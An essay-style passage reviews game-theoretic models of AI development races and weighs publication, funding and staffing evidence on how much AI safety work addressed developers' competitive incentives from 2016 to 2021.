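The claim about information has held up worst. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, objected to the 2013 model's assumption that the team with the highest score is certain to win. In their two-state model, a higher score only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter *m*, which they call decisiveness. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. As *m* grows without limit, their model approaches the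 2013 one.

In the plotted example, public information is riskier than private information only when *m* is above about 6. In a less predictable race, a leader with a close rival gains less by cutting corners, so it is more careful. A state that knows only its own weakness changes its behaviour less. The 2013 formulas already give a risk of about 49.5 per cent in both cases for the same enmity and μ. No information was at least as safe as private information throughout.

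The original model counts only the winner's carelessness as a source of disaster, but Emery-Xu and colleagues also count the loser's. This makes the race more dangerous because losers tend to be the weaker and more reckless side, and because each state has less reason to take precautions when part of the danger comes from its rival.

Models from 2026 add decisions over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. At moderate levels of danger, racing and pacing can both be equilibria, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research favours pacing. But in one version of the model, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can.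 In that case, technical progress makes pacing easier, but each firm still has to expect the other to pace itself.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh with the same kind of set-up, in which hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. This is nearly the reverse of the 2013 warning about information. Unlike firms that choose only once, firms that choose repeatedly can hold back on condition that their rivals do, but they need to see what their rivals are doing. Emery-Xu and colleagues had already suggested that information would play this different role once agreements were possible. The 2013 result therefore does not support secrecy in general.

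The more basic result has held up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats underinvestment in safety due to competition as a familiar mechanism, and credits the 2016 article with showing how the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. It also reports that Bueno de Mesquita and others found that an industry split among more firms shifts resources towards speed, which agrees with the usual effect of adding teams in the original model.

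Researchers have also begun to test such games on people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players to develop less safely, which fits the models in which weak or trailing teams take the most risk. The experiment's payoffs create a strong temptation to be careless. Two careful developers can expect 59 points each. Before accounting for setbacks, two careless developers can expect 68 each, and a careless developer facing a careful one can expect 121.6 while its rival can expect 5.4.

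Suppose each player must be either always careful or always careless. Mutual carelessness is the only equilibrium if a careless player's chance of a setback is below 51.5 per cent, and mutual care is the only one if that chance is above 92.1 per cent. Between those thresholds, both are equilibria. The thresholds depend on the points the experimenters chose, so they are not estimates for the real industry. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play a similar game and found that the models followed more extreme policies than people do, which makes them poor substitutes for human players.

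### Could talk of a race start one?

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, published *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They worried that describing AI development as a race could help cause one, even if nobody was racing yet. A government that hears it is behind may spend more on speed, treat cooperation as a weakness and trust its rivals less. Ó hÉigeartaigh knew the formal work well, since Armstrong and colleagues thank him for discussions.

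The models make it plausible that talk of a race could make the race more dangerous, because each side's behaviour in them depends on what it believes. In Askell and colleagues' game, for example, a company that comes to doubt its rival's care has less reason to be careful itself. Such talk may also raise enmity between rivals, and in the 2013 model more enmity never makes the race safer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues recount how, in October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build long-range missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented the build-up by credibly revealing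 its real strength.

That example only partly supports Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Khrushchev's boast did harm because it was false and the other side could not check it, so the case is as much a reason for accurate public information as for careful language. Developers who never discuss racing also cannot agree on how to avoid it, and the two Cambridge researchers did discuss it themselves.

The worry may also explain why the literature on competition was small. Some researchers may have chosen to publish little because they thought it safer, which would not be neglect. But showing this would require evidence from people who held back for that reason, and the warning came only in 2018, halfway through the period.

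### Who used the models

In May 2026, Crossref, an index of scholarly publications, listed 85 works that cite the journal version of *Racing to the Precipice*. That count includes several years of citations after 2021. It can't be compared with a count for *Concrete Problems* from another index, because indexes differ in how many preprints and conference papers they cover. The count alone shows that the model had readers, but not whether it had many for a paper of its kind.

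The citing works described above come mostly from economics, political science and AI policy. Naudé and Dimitri asked how governments could influence the number of teams, which the 2013 model took as given. The windfall paper used the model to study a promise by developers to share very large profits. Emery-Xu and colleagues generalised the model for scholars of international relations.

*Concrete Problems* does not cite the model, although it cites other work from FHI and the FHI report was almost three years old by then.

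Technical researchers may have understood the dangers of racing even if they did not cite the formal models. Christiano's case for competitive methods rests on the central idea of the 2013 model, and a researcher could understand that incentive without solving for an equilibrium. The formal models help show which conditions make the problem worse, though their answers about the value of information changed with their assumptions.

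### What the models could not tell an engineer

An engineer who read *Racing to the Precipice* in 2016 would have learned that rivals might push her employer to lower *s*, its level of safety, but not how to relate *s* to her work. In the model, *s* is a number between 0 and 1, and a team gains exactly as much progress as it gives up in safety. A real team has to decide whether to run another month of tests or keep a second operator in the car, and the model doesn't show how to convert either choice into *s*. Dafoe asked for this conversion in 2018, when he called for a safety production function.

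Teams in the model also know exactly how safe they are, but Uber's developers did not know how badly their software would handle a woman crossing the road outside a crosswalk. A company can lower its safety without deciding to, and it cannot find the fault by calculating what its rivals will do.

Nobody had measured the other quantities either. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and suggest judging it by how confident the participants sound about rapid progress. Han and colleagues turned to theory because they had no easy access to data on the AI race. Their advice depends on whether the chance of a setback is above or below certain thresholds, and a regulator in 2019 had no estimate of that chance to compare with the thresholds.

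The 2013 model also fits some decisions better than others. Its only prize goes to the first team to build a transformative AI, and it leaves out customers, courts and earlier products, so it is little use for deciding whether a company should release a language model in June or wait until September. The model by Han and colleagues is closer to that situation because developers earn an income in every round, but its careful and careless developers still differ only in speed, cost and the chance of a setback or of being caught.

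Armstrong and colleagues also made a recommendation for people who choose technical research. They thought the best available way to make skill count for more might be to favour approaches to AI in which skimping on precautions gains little. This is close to the later idea of a low alignment tax. In their model, halving the progress lost per unit of safety is equivalent to doubling μ. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, this reduces the risk from 33 to 8 per cent with private information, and from 42 to 23 per cent with public information. But the model doesn't identify which approaches have this property. To find out, someone would have to build similar systems with and without the precautions and compare their performance and the time and money each required.

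## How much was published on incentives

The race models show that some researchers studied competition between AI developers, but a few models are little evidence of how much attention the subject got. Several teams have counted AI safety publications, but none had a category for competition between developers. Any estimate has to come from broader categories such as "AI policy", "governance" and "meta safety", which also cover forecasting, technical standards and governments' own use of AI.

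At least 12 works published from 2016 to 2021 deal with competition in some depth. The 2013 race model reached a journal in 2016. Dafoe's agenda, the model by Naudé and Dimitri, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about talk of a race appeared in 2018. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, Askell and colleagues, and Han and colleagues each published one in 2019. ARCHES, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* and a second paper by Han's group appeared in 2020, and the windfall paper and Critch's essay on multipolar failure in 2021. A systematic search would find more, but these are enough to refute the claim that such work was absent, at least from 2018.

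### Policy research up to 2020

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found no significant amount of work on AI policy until 2018, followed by two years of strong growth. They also found that work on AI ethics had been growing steadily since 2003. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019 on 11 topics, including AI policy, AI ethics, reward hacking and safe exploration. They adjusted each search in Scopus until samples suggested that about 90 per cent of the results were relevant, then ran it in all three databases.

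Juric and colleagues also ranked the journals that published most on technical safety and on ethics. They didn't rank journals on governance because there were too few governance papers. Their ethics ranking includes journals with only 14 articles, so the leading governance journals presumably had fewer.

These findings fit the history of the institutions and support the critics for the first half of the period, when the division of labour that defenders describe had hardly begun. But some technical topics also had small literatures. Juric and colleagues described reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift, three of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, as only just emerging. They listed six surveys of AI policy but only one of safe exploration. One of the six, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's *Beyond MAD?* (2018), is about the race for artificial general intelligence and raises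 the count from 12 to 13.

They also criticized the content of policy research, writing that there were many papers related to AI governance but "a severe lack of concrete AI policy suggestions". That criticism would apply to much of the work on racing too. For example, Askell and colleagues suggested ways for developers to cooperate but did not draft an agreement.

The count of technical safety articles covers a much broader field than the one the critics have in mind. The journal with the most such articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249, and common keywords included decision trees, fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms. Most of these articles were probably about making ordinary software more reliable or easier to explain. There were far fewer articles on AI policy, but that difference is weak evidence about researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI or MIRI.

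A bibliography from the end of 2020, *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, comes closer to covering those researchers. Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel compiled it to help donors compare organisations that work on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They tried to list everything that 17 such organisations produced from 2016 to 2020 in conventional formats, such as articles, preprints and reports, and found about 360 items. They credited an item to an organisation if the organisation employed an author or had funded the work.

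Riedel and Deibel sorted the items into two subject areas. Technical safety covers the design and understanding of AI systems. Meta safety covers planning, forecasting, governance, deployment strategy and policy, so most work on racing would belong there. They gave several counts of technical work for the last two years:

| Technical safety works | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional formats, the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 |
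| Conventional formats, all organisations | 92 | 82 |
| With blog posts and other web content | 125 | 161 |

The fall in the first row affected all four of the largest contributors to technical safety: the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI. Meta safety output did not fall, and its conference papers increased. Riedel and Deibel warned against concluding that researchers were moving from technical problems to governance. They considered the pandemic, late reporting and a shift to blogs as possible explanations for the fall, but found none of them convincing.

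A split by organisation wouldn't separate technical research from governance, because FHI was both the main centre for strategy research and one of the largest producers of technical work.

The database does not show how much of the field's output concerned competition. Technical papers by the 17 organisations from 2019 and 2020 account for 123 of the roughly 360 items. The remaining 237 or so include all the meta safety items from the five years, along with technical papers from the other three years. Riedel and Deibel did not subdivide meta safety, though they hoped to add categories such as governance later.

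A rough ratio can still be calculated for 2019. The count by name includes three works on competition from that year, and the database lists 92 technical publications, or about 30 for every work on competition. If a thorough search tripled the number of works on competition, the ratio would still be about ten to one. This is the best numerical support for the critics within the period, although it compares a minimum with a fairly complete list. It also doesn't show whether ten to one was too high.

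### Where a paper on racing ends up

Any such ratio depends on how one classifies work on both the design of AI systems and the incentives of their developers. Riedel and Deibel counted academic reviews of technical safety as technical. They listed ARCHES as a review, so under that rule its analysis of development races would count toward the technical total. They left web content, such as Christiano's essay on competitive alignment methods, out of their main analysis.

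They also required that concern about transformative AI had motivated the work, and excluded papers that the researchers would probably have written anyway. In a discussion of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, one of its compilers called papers by Hendrycks, later first author on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, "very borderline" for this reason. This rule would exclude an economist's general study of why firms in a race cut corners, however useful it was to an AI developer. Research by outsiders was also less likely to appear in the main count. Naudé and Dimitri's model, for example, would be included only if one of the 17 organisations had employed or funded them.

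*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a later review, shows how a method of classification can almost guarantee that competition will be missing. In November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Scopus and Web of Science for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems*. They kept 383 after screening titles and abstracts and then reading full texts.

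They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types, none of which was competition between developers. The most common was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The others were lack of monitoring, misspecified systems, lack of control, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks, changing data, and undesirable behaviour, such as a system tampering with its own reward.

Treating this result as evidence of neglect is close to circular. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh based their risk types on a DeepMind scheme for technical risks, and they excluded any paper whose stated motivation did not include "a clear need for developing safe AI algorithms". A paper modelling an AI race could easily pass the keyword search, because it would mention AI, safety and development, but fail that condition. They set out to look for governance recommendations among the remedies that papers proposed, but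 none of their categories of method is about governance. One of their risk types does include research on whether a system is safe in its wider deployment setting.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, categorized research differently. They compared safety research with ethics research, using 114 keywords for the first and 102 for the second. Their safety keywords include "AI arms race", "multipolar dynamics" and "race to the bottom", while "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are ethics keywords. A paper about an arms race would therefore count as safety, a paper about regulation as ethics, and a paper on how regulation could prevent an arms race as mixed.

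The paper on the arms race would also have to pass a second filter, in which Roytburg and Miller used a language model to reject papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. Their instructions to the model defined safety as technical work, so it might well have rejected a study of companies' incentives that had matched the safety keywords.

### The same papers with different denominators

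Even if everyone agreed on which papers concern incentives, they would still have to decide what to compare them with. One study of conference papers is detailed enough to show how much that choice matters. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examined whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. It classified 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, seven on machine learning or language processing and three on ethics and society. Only eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

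Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify each paper as ethics, safety, reliability, or general machine learning, based on its title and abstract. They then had another model check the ethics and safety papers and assign each a narrower subject. They ended with 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. Of the safety papers, 28 were about governance and policy, including six on strategy or forecasting and one on the welfare of AI systems. The ethics class included another 183 papers on governance and law, most of them about regulation and standards.

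These figures allow at least four answers to the question of how much research was on governance:

| Governance papers counted | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 28 in the safety class | all 69,290 papers | 0.04% |
| 211 in either class | all 69,290 papers | 0.3% |
| 28 in the safety class | 2,182 safety papers | 1.3% |
| 211 in either class | 2,365 papers on safety or governance | 8.9% |

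The last denominator is the 2,182 safety papers plus the 183 governance papers from the ethics class. All four shares come from the same data, but the highest is more than 200 times the lowest. None of the shares measures work on competition, which would be only part of the governance total.

The right comparison depends on the claim being tested. Someone who compares governance with all of machine learning is criticising the whole discipline, most of which had no interest in safety either. In 2020, only 34 of the 6,946 papers at these conferences, or 0.5 per cent, were about safety. Governance's share of safety papers alone is low partly because of how safety is defined, as researchers who study companies usually publish under another heading. To test the defence that two fields divided the work between them, the right denominator is safety and governance papers together. This gives governance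 its highest share, 8.9 per cent, which is still only about one governance paper for every ten on safety.

The size of the safety class is open to dispute. Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition, centred on the misuse or loss of control of highly capable systems, because companies' safety frameworks use it. They put robustness in narrow models in the reliability class. *Concrete Problems* lists robustness to distributional shift as one of its five problems, so their safety class excludes some research on that agenda.

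To check how much the definition of safety mattered, Silva and Oduro compared their classifications with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers. The two teams mostly agreed about ethics. But of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, Silva and Oduro put only 27 per cent in that class. They classed 31 per cent as reliability, 32 per cent as general machine learning and 10 per cent as ethics. The share of governance looks smaller under the broader definition of safety, so critics and defenders can each choose the definition that suits their case.

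The total for a single year varies in the same way. Riedel and Deibel's database lists 50, 82 or 161 technical safety works for 2020, depending on whether one includes outside organisations and web content. Silva and Oduro's 34 safety papers for that year may include a few on governance. Three papers on competition would equal 9 per cent of the smallest of these totals and 2 per cent of the largest.

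### What changed after 2021

Most of the papers in Silva and Oduro's study are too recent to show what researchers neglected between 2016 and 2021. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 2,022 appeared between 2023 and 2025, and the other 160 appeared in the three years before. The study is better evidence of what happened as the field grew. Safety's share of papers rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, when it overtook ethics.

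Governance made up only 1.3 per cent of safety papers across the six years, while interpretability alone had 761 papers. This suggests that a shortage of researchers was not the only reason for the lack of work on incentives, since governance might otherwise have become a substantial part of the field as it grew. But several technical subjects at the centre of public debate were just as rare. Research on controlling AI systems that may be hostile, on deceptive systems, on tests for dangerous capabilities and on biological risk also came to 28 papers in total. The low numbers may therefore reflect what conferences accept, or where people prefer to publish, as much as what the field considers important.

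The study also supports, for the later years, Raji and Dobbe's complaint that safety researchers pay too little attention to engineering in practice. Only 0.8 per cent of safety papers drew evidence from deployed systems and 0.4 per cent involved an audit, while 94 per cent relied on automated measurements. The share drawing on deployed systems was higher among ethics papers but still low, at 4.8 per cent.

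A paper can present evidence from a deployed system without addressing deployment incentives. For example, it might measure how often a medical chatbot gives bad advice without examining why its maker released it that month. The figures also depend on abstracts, which may leave out evidence from deployed systems. Silva and Oduro had a second model repeat the check on whether safety or ethics was a main aim of each paper, and it agreed with the first model in 85 per cent of cases. Much of that agreement could have arisen by chance, because most papers passed the check. One of the two researchers reviewed 34 disagreements and agreed with the first model in 29.

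### Did the separate fields work together?

A division of labour works best if people on each side know what the others have found, and co-authorship is one sign of contact between them. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship in safety and ethics, using 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They reported that, among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same category. They also found that a few well-connected authors provided most of the links between the fields.

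Roytburg and Miller describe this as a deep division, but some of their other results suggest a milder one. Just over half of the authors in the network were in neither the pure safety nor the pure ethics category, because their papers had matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also calculated the share of author pairs within five steps of each other, where each step leads from one co-author to the next. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. The share was 17 per cent for a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, 15 per cent for two ethics researchers, and 24 per cent for two safety researchers.

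The study is also only indirect evidence about incentives. Its ethics category is mostly about fairness, privacy and accountability, with governance as one subject among many. It would not include the collaborations that matter most to the defenders' case, because papers such as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* did not appear at the conferences the study covers.

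Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, mapped 3,550 papers and described four ways people deal with the tensions between safety and ethics: confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and work on shared problems. Dafoe's separation of technical safety from governance looks like coexistence in separate compartments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour work on shared problems, which would suit Dafoe's request for a safety production function.

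### What the counts leave out

Conference counts leave out most of the writing described in the earlier sections. Dafoe's agenda was a report from an Oxford institute. ARCHES and the paper by Askell and colleagues were preprints, which both conference studies exclude. *Concrete Problems*, the paper that started the dispute, was also a preprint, so a similar count for 2016 would have left it out.

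Online essays are even harder to count. Christiano's argument for competitive methods and Critch's stories of multipolar failure both appeared as essays, so a search of journals would miss some of the most direct discussion of competition by technical researchers. Riedel and Deibel's database contained 358 web items, 161 of them posts on the AI Alignment Forum, LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. One of the compilers told a reader that their selection of web content had been "pretty random". Adding these items might raise the number of works on competition, but it would also raise the total number of technical works.

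Some work never became public. By 2020 MIRI did not publish its research by default, and the only papers from that year that the database credits to it were ones MIRI had first released years earlier. Juric and colleagues suspected that decisions not to publish had reduced the counts for reward hacking and for interruptibility, the study of how to let people switch a system off. Outsiders also see little of what companies decide internally. A policy researcher at OpenAI or DeepMind who urged a manager to postpone a release for another month of tests would have been working directly on deployment incentives, whether or not the manager agreed, and might have published nothing about it.

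A count also gives every item equal weight. Dafoe's agenda, with its dozens of research questions about AI governance, adds one to its total, and so does an item that may improve a classifier by one percentage point. Citation counts don't solve this problem. Riedel and Deibel say citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper, and compare them to the most discussed topics on Twitter, which are not the most important ones. They also note that papers on the border of safety research can dominate citation rankings because they have wider audiences.

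Researchers who study AI competition can also borrow from older subjects. Economists had models of technology races before anyone applied them to AI, and Dafoe's agenda cites one such model. Researchers studying reward hacking in modern learning systems had fewer established results to draw on. The same number of new papers on each topic would therefore not have meant equal knowledge of both, and a smaller literature on racing could have been enough if people had used the older work well.

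A count of papers is a poor guide to how many there should have been, which depends on tractability as well as importance. Uber's managers did not need a new theory to know that a second operator made a test car safer. Another paper on why companies remove such safeguards might have helped a regulator write a rule, or it might have added nothing new. By contrast, nobody knew how to give a robot a reward it could not exploit, and finding out required more research. A critic who thinks ten technical papers for every one on competition was too many has to argue that the next paper on competition would have reduced the risk more than the next technical paper.

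## Where the money and the people went

If technical researchers left competition to another field, someone had to fund that field. Budgets and staff numbers can show whether anyone did, and they also cover people who do not appear in publication counts.

### Spending up to 2016

In 2014, technical safety research and strategy research had similar budgets. Over the next two years, technical budgets grew almost fivefold, while strategy budgets nearly doubled. These figures come from AI Impacts, which drew on published budgets, grant abstracts and conversations with researchers.

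| Spending ($ millions) | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.65 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| Ethics, outreach and training | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Strategy's share of the total | 46% | 28% | 23% |

AI Impacts reports that strategy budgets grew by about 20 per cent in 2016, but the individual budgets it lists imply growth of about 60 per cent. Either way, strategy budgets grew more slowly than technical budgets, which doubled that year.

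Even the strategy line overstates spending on competition. Most of it paid for FHI's broad research on humanity's long-term prospects, and it also includes a project on computational complexity and another on AI threats to the financial system. The item closest to work on competition is the Global Politics of AI group at Yale, where Dafoe then worked. AI Impacts guessed that the group spent $20,000 in 2016, and most of its members worked for little or no pay.

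In February 2017, AI Impacts warned that funding for non-technical work had not kept up with funding for technical work, which could leave gaps, including in guidance on long-run strategy. It thought the likely cause was the lack of a clear way to train strategy researchers, and it suggested setting up a master's or doctoral course. So at the start of the period, funding did not match a division of labour between technical and non-technical work.

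### Open Philanthropy's large grants

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, became a major funder of both technical safety and governance. The table shows its grants to three of its best-known recipients, including the largest grants it made for AI risk in these years.

| Awarded | Recipient | Sum | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $0.5 million | General support, despite strong reservations about its research |
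| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | General support and a partnership, with a seat on the board |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years | General support, mostly for salaries |
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million over five years | Launch of a think tank on security and emerging technology |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2.65 million over two years | General support |
| 2020 | MIRI | $7.70 million | General support |
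| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | Extra support, particularly for work on AI and security |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.92 million over three years | General support |

CSET received $101.9 million and MIRI $14.6 million. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, put CSET's last grant at $42 million instead of $38.92 million, but CSET's total exceeds $100 million either way. The table's totals are partial because it leaves out many other grants, including those to GovAI and to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

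The OpenAI grant is the hardest to classify. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the governance grants, estimated what percentage of each grant supported governance. For the OpenAI grant, he estimated between 35 and 90 per cent. He called these figures guesses and said they played no official part in budgeting. When Open Philanthropy made the grant, most of OpenAI's work was technical research to advance AI, so someone else could reasonably class nearly all of the grant as technical. The choice greatly affects the ratio of technical to governance funding.

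| How the eight grants are treated | Governance ($ millions) | Technical ($ millions) | Governance to technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grant is all technical | 101.9 | 44.6 | 2.3 to 1 |
| OpenAI's grant is 35% governance | 112.4 | 34.1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| OpenAI's grant is 90% governance | 128.9 | 17.6 | 7.3 to 1 |
| OpenAI's grant is left out | 101.9 | 14.6 | 7 to 1 |
| CSET's first grant is left out, and OpenAI's is technical | 46.9 | 44.6 | 1.1 to 1 |
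| All CSET grants are left out, and OpenAI's is technical | 0 | 44.6 | No governance money |

Governance leads in every row except the last, and a single recipient accounts for that lead. If OpenAI's grant is counted as technical, the omitted technical grants would have to exceed the omitted governance grants by $57 million for the two totals to be equal.

The comparison depends as much on how money is dated as on how it is categorised. AI Impacts counted money when organisations spent it, while the table counts it when Open Philanthropy awarded it. If CSET spent its first and last grants evenly over their terms and the $8 million at once, it would have spent about $46 million by the end of 2021, roughly the total that MIRI and OpenAI received. CSET received no money before 2019, so governance work had much less funding in the first half of the period.

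The full list of governance grants shows the same late start. Open Philanthropy names 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that it made at least partly for their effect on governance. Muehlhauser rated 22 of them as more than 90 per cent governance. Open Philanthropy made seven of those from 2016 to 2018, one in 2019 and 14 in 2020.

### What the governance money paid for

Little of the money was labelled as being for work on the incentives of AI developers. At least 12 of the 22 grants went to organisations known mainly for work on foreign policy or security, such as the RAND Corporation, the Wilson Center and the Center for a New American Security.

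CSET shows that such work deals with competition only partly. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), its funder, Open Philanthropy, said that national security officials often care too much about technological superiority, a view it took from *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. On this view, superiority does not prevent accidents or the harmful effects that emerge from a system of rivals. Open Philanthropy named arms races among those effects and feared that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" would make the risks much worse.

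So concern about racing was one reason for the largest grant in the table, but the concern was about races between states. CSET's goals were to assess technology in countries that interest US policymakers, write briefings for officials, and train people for policy jobs. According to The Hoya, CSET had produced more than 120 reports by the time of its last grant, on subjects such as military AI, robotics patents, and methods that need little data. Such work may help a government judge a rival's strength, but it is less useful for understanding commercial pressure.

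Some governance money paid for training. Open Philanthropy's list includes scholarships, and in December 2021 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $246,564 for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy. A fellow might later write rules that penalize carelessness, but might equally spend a career protecting computer networks.

Other grants supported work that is partly technical. Open Philanthropy funded two studies on assurance, meaning ways to become confident that an AI system will behave as it should. Muehlhauser lists both as governance, though *Concrete Problems* would be a natural starting point for their subject.

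Three grants for Dafoe's work, one through Yale in 2017 and two through Oxford in 2018 and 2020, are the most likely to have supported research on races between developers. The $30 million for OpenAI may also have supported it, since the grant was for general support and covered the years when Askell and Brundage wrote about commercial pressure there. A search for grants with "competition" in the title would miss all four.

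Some, but not all, of CSET's $101.9 million should therefore count as spending on incentives. If a tenth went to work on races, that would be about $10 million, more than two-thirds of MIRI's total. Nobody has published a breakdown showing the actual share.

The technical total also mixes different kinds of work. AI Impacts called for more senior researchers to take up *Concrete Problems*, and noted that MIRI's agenda put little emphasis on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Grants to MIRI were therefore not mainly grants for the agenda that critics blame. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy explains that it increased its support after a leading machine learning researcher praised MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that have not yet been proved. It was still sceptical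 of the approach, but thought that MIRI's research might prove extremely valuable because it differed so much from other work on safety.

### How many people worked on each side

The order is reversed for headcounts. At the end of 2022, a year after the period ended, about 400 people worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI, and about three-quarters of them did technical research. The estimate of 400 has a 90 per cent range of 200 to 1,000. It averages the results of three methods, which disagree widely about the share of people doing technical research.

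| Method, 2022 | Technical | Governance and strategy | Technical to governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff listed in a database of AI safety organisations | 196 | 151 | 1.3 to 1 |
| An earlier headcount, adjusted to include part of academic research | 580 | 100 | 5.8 to 1 |
| A list of organisations, with an estimate of the researchers at each | 267 | 81 | 3.3 to 1 |

Much of the difference comes from how one counts academics. Many people in computer science departments do work that bears on safety, and the result depends on what fraction of them one includes. Under the second method, the estimate for technical researchers ranges from 125 to 1,848.

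The third method adapts a count by Stephen McAleese, who originally found 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers using staff lists, answers from employees, publication records and LinkedIn. CSET received most of the governance money in the grants table, but it accounts for only ten of the 86 non-technical researchers. A reader objected that even ten was too many because the centre was not focused on AI safety.

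Governance received more grant money than technical research but had fewer people in the headcounts, largely because the grants and the headcounts cover different groups. The grants paid for a large security think tank, but the headcounts exclude most of its staff. Universities and companies paid many of the technical researchers, so the grants table leaves them out.

Estimates made closer to the period cover only technical safety, with about 50 full-time researchers in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. These numbers are much lower than the 2022 figures, partly because the field was growing and partly because the earlier estimates used narrower definitions. There are no matching figures for governance, so the three-to-one ratio of 2022 is only a rough guide to the ratio in 2021.

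By 2025 the gap had narrowed. McAleese's updated count has about 620 people at active technical organisations and 489 at non-technical ones, a ratio of 1.3 to 1. He found the organisations by web search and with an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. The result is closer to a count of people at safety organisations than of people working on safety. A researcher at one Cambridge centre thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the relevant kind of governance, and another reader said the list missed many Chinese groups and undercounted his own laboratory.

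Part of the later growth came from governments. The UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US centre for AI standards account for 85 of the 489 people, and none of these bodies existed before 2023. They have some power or influence over developers that university researchers lacked, but this part of the 2025 governance workforce came too late to affect what happened from 2016 to 2021.

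### What the laboratories paid for

Grant totals also exclude spending by the companies whose decisions critics care about. AI Impacts estimated that DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain together spent $1.6 million on technical safety in 2016, about a third of all technical safety spending. Technical spending was three times strategy spending with these companies included, and twice without them. The $1.6 million figure is rough because it multiplies an approximate number of researchers by $300,000 each for salary, overheads and computing.

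The companies also employed people on the governance side. McAleese's 2022 count includes 20 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, 20 at DeepMind and 15 at Anthropic, plus ten people in non-technical work at OpenAI and ten at DeepMind. At the 2016 rate of $300,000 a person, which is probably too low for 2022, the technical teams would cost $16.5 million a year and the non-technical teams $6 million. By comparison, CSET's first grant was worth $11 million a year. Company payrolls were therefore large enough to change any ratio based on grants alone.

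Payroll comparisons are also biased, because they make technical safety look larger where companies compete to hire its staff. Several researchers moved from non-profits to DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016, and AI Impacts warned that such a move could multiply a person's measured cost by about ten without a matching rise in output.

The largest sums went to making AI more capable, rather than to technical safety or work on competition and deployment incentives. By a rough estimate, the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing the worst risks from AI, while companies spent billions on capabilities. Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI was almost ten times the value of all three CSET grants combined. This corporate spending funded the race to build more capable AI, and no philanthropist could have matched it.

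A board seat gave a funder more direct access to a developer's decisions than a research grant could. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit of its grant to OpenAI to come from their partnership. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and share oversight of safety and governance with another member. He planned to encourage alignment research and close analysis of future policy problems.

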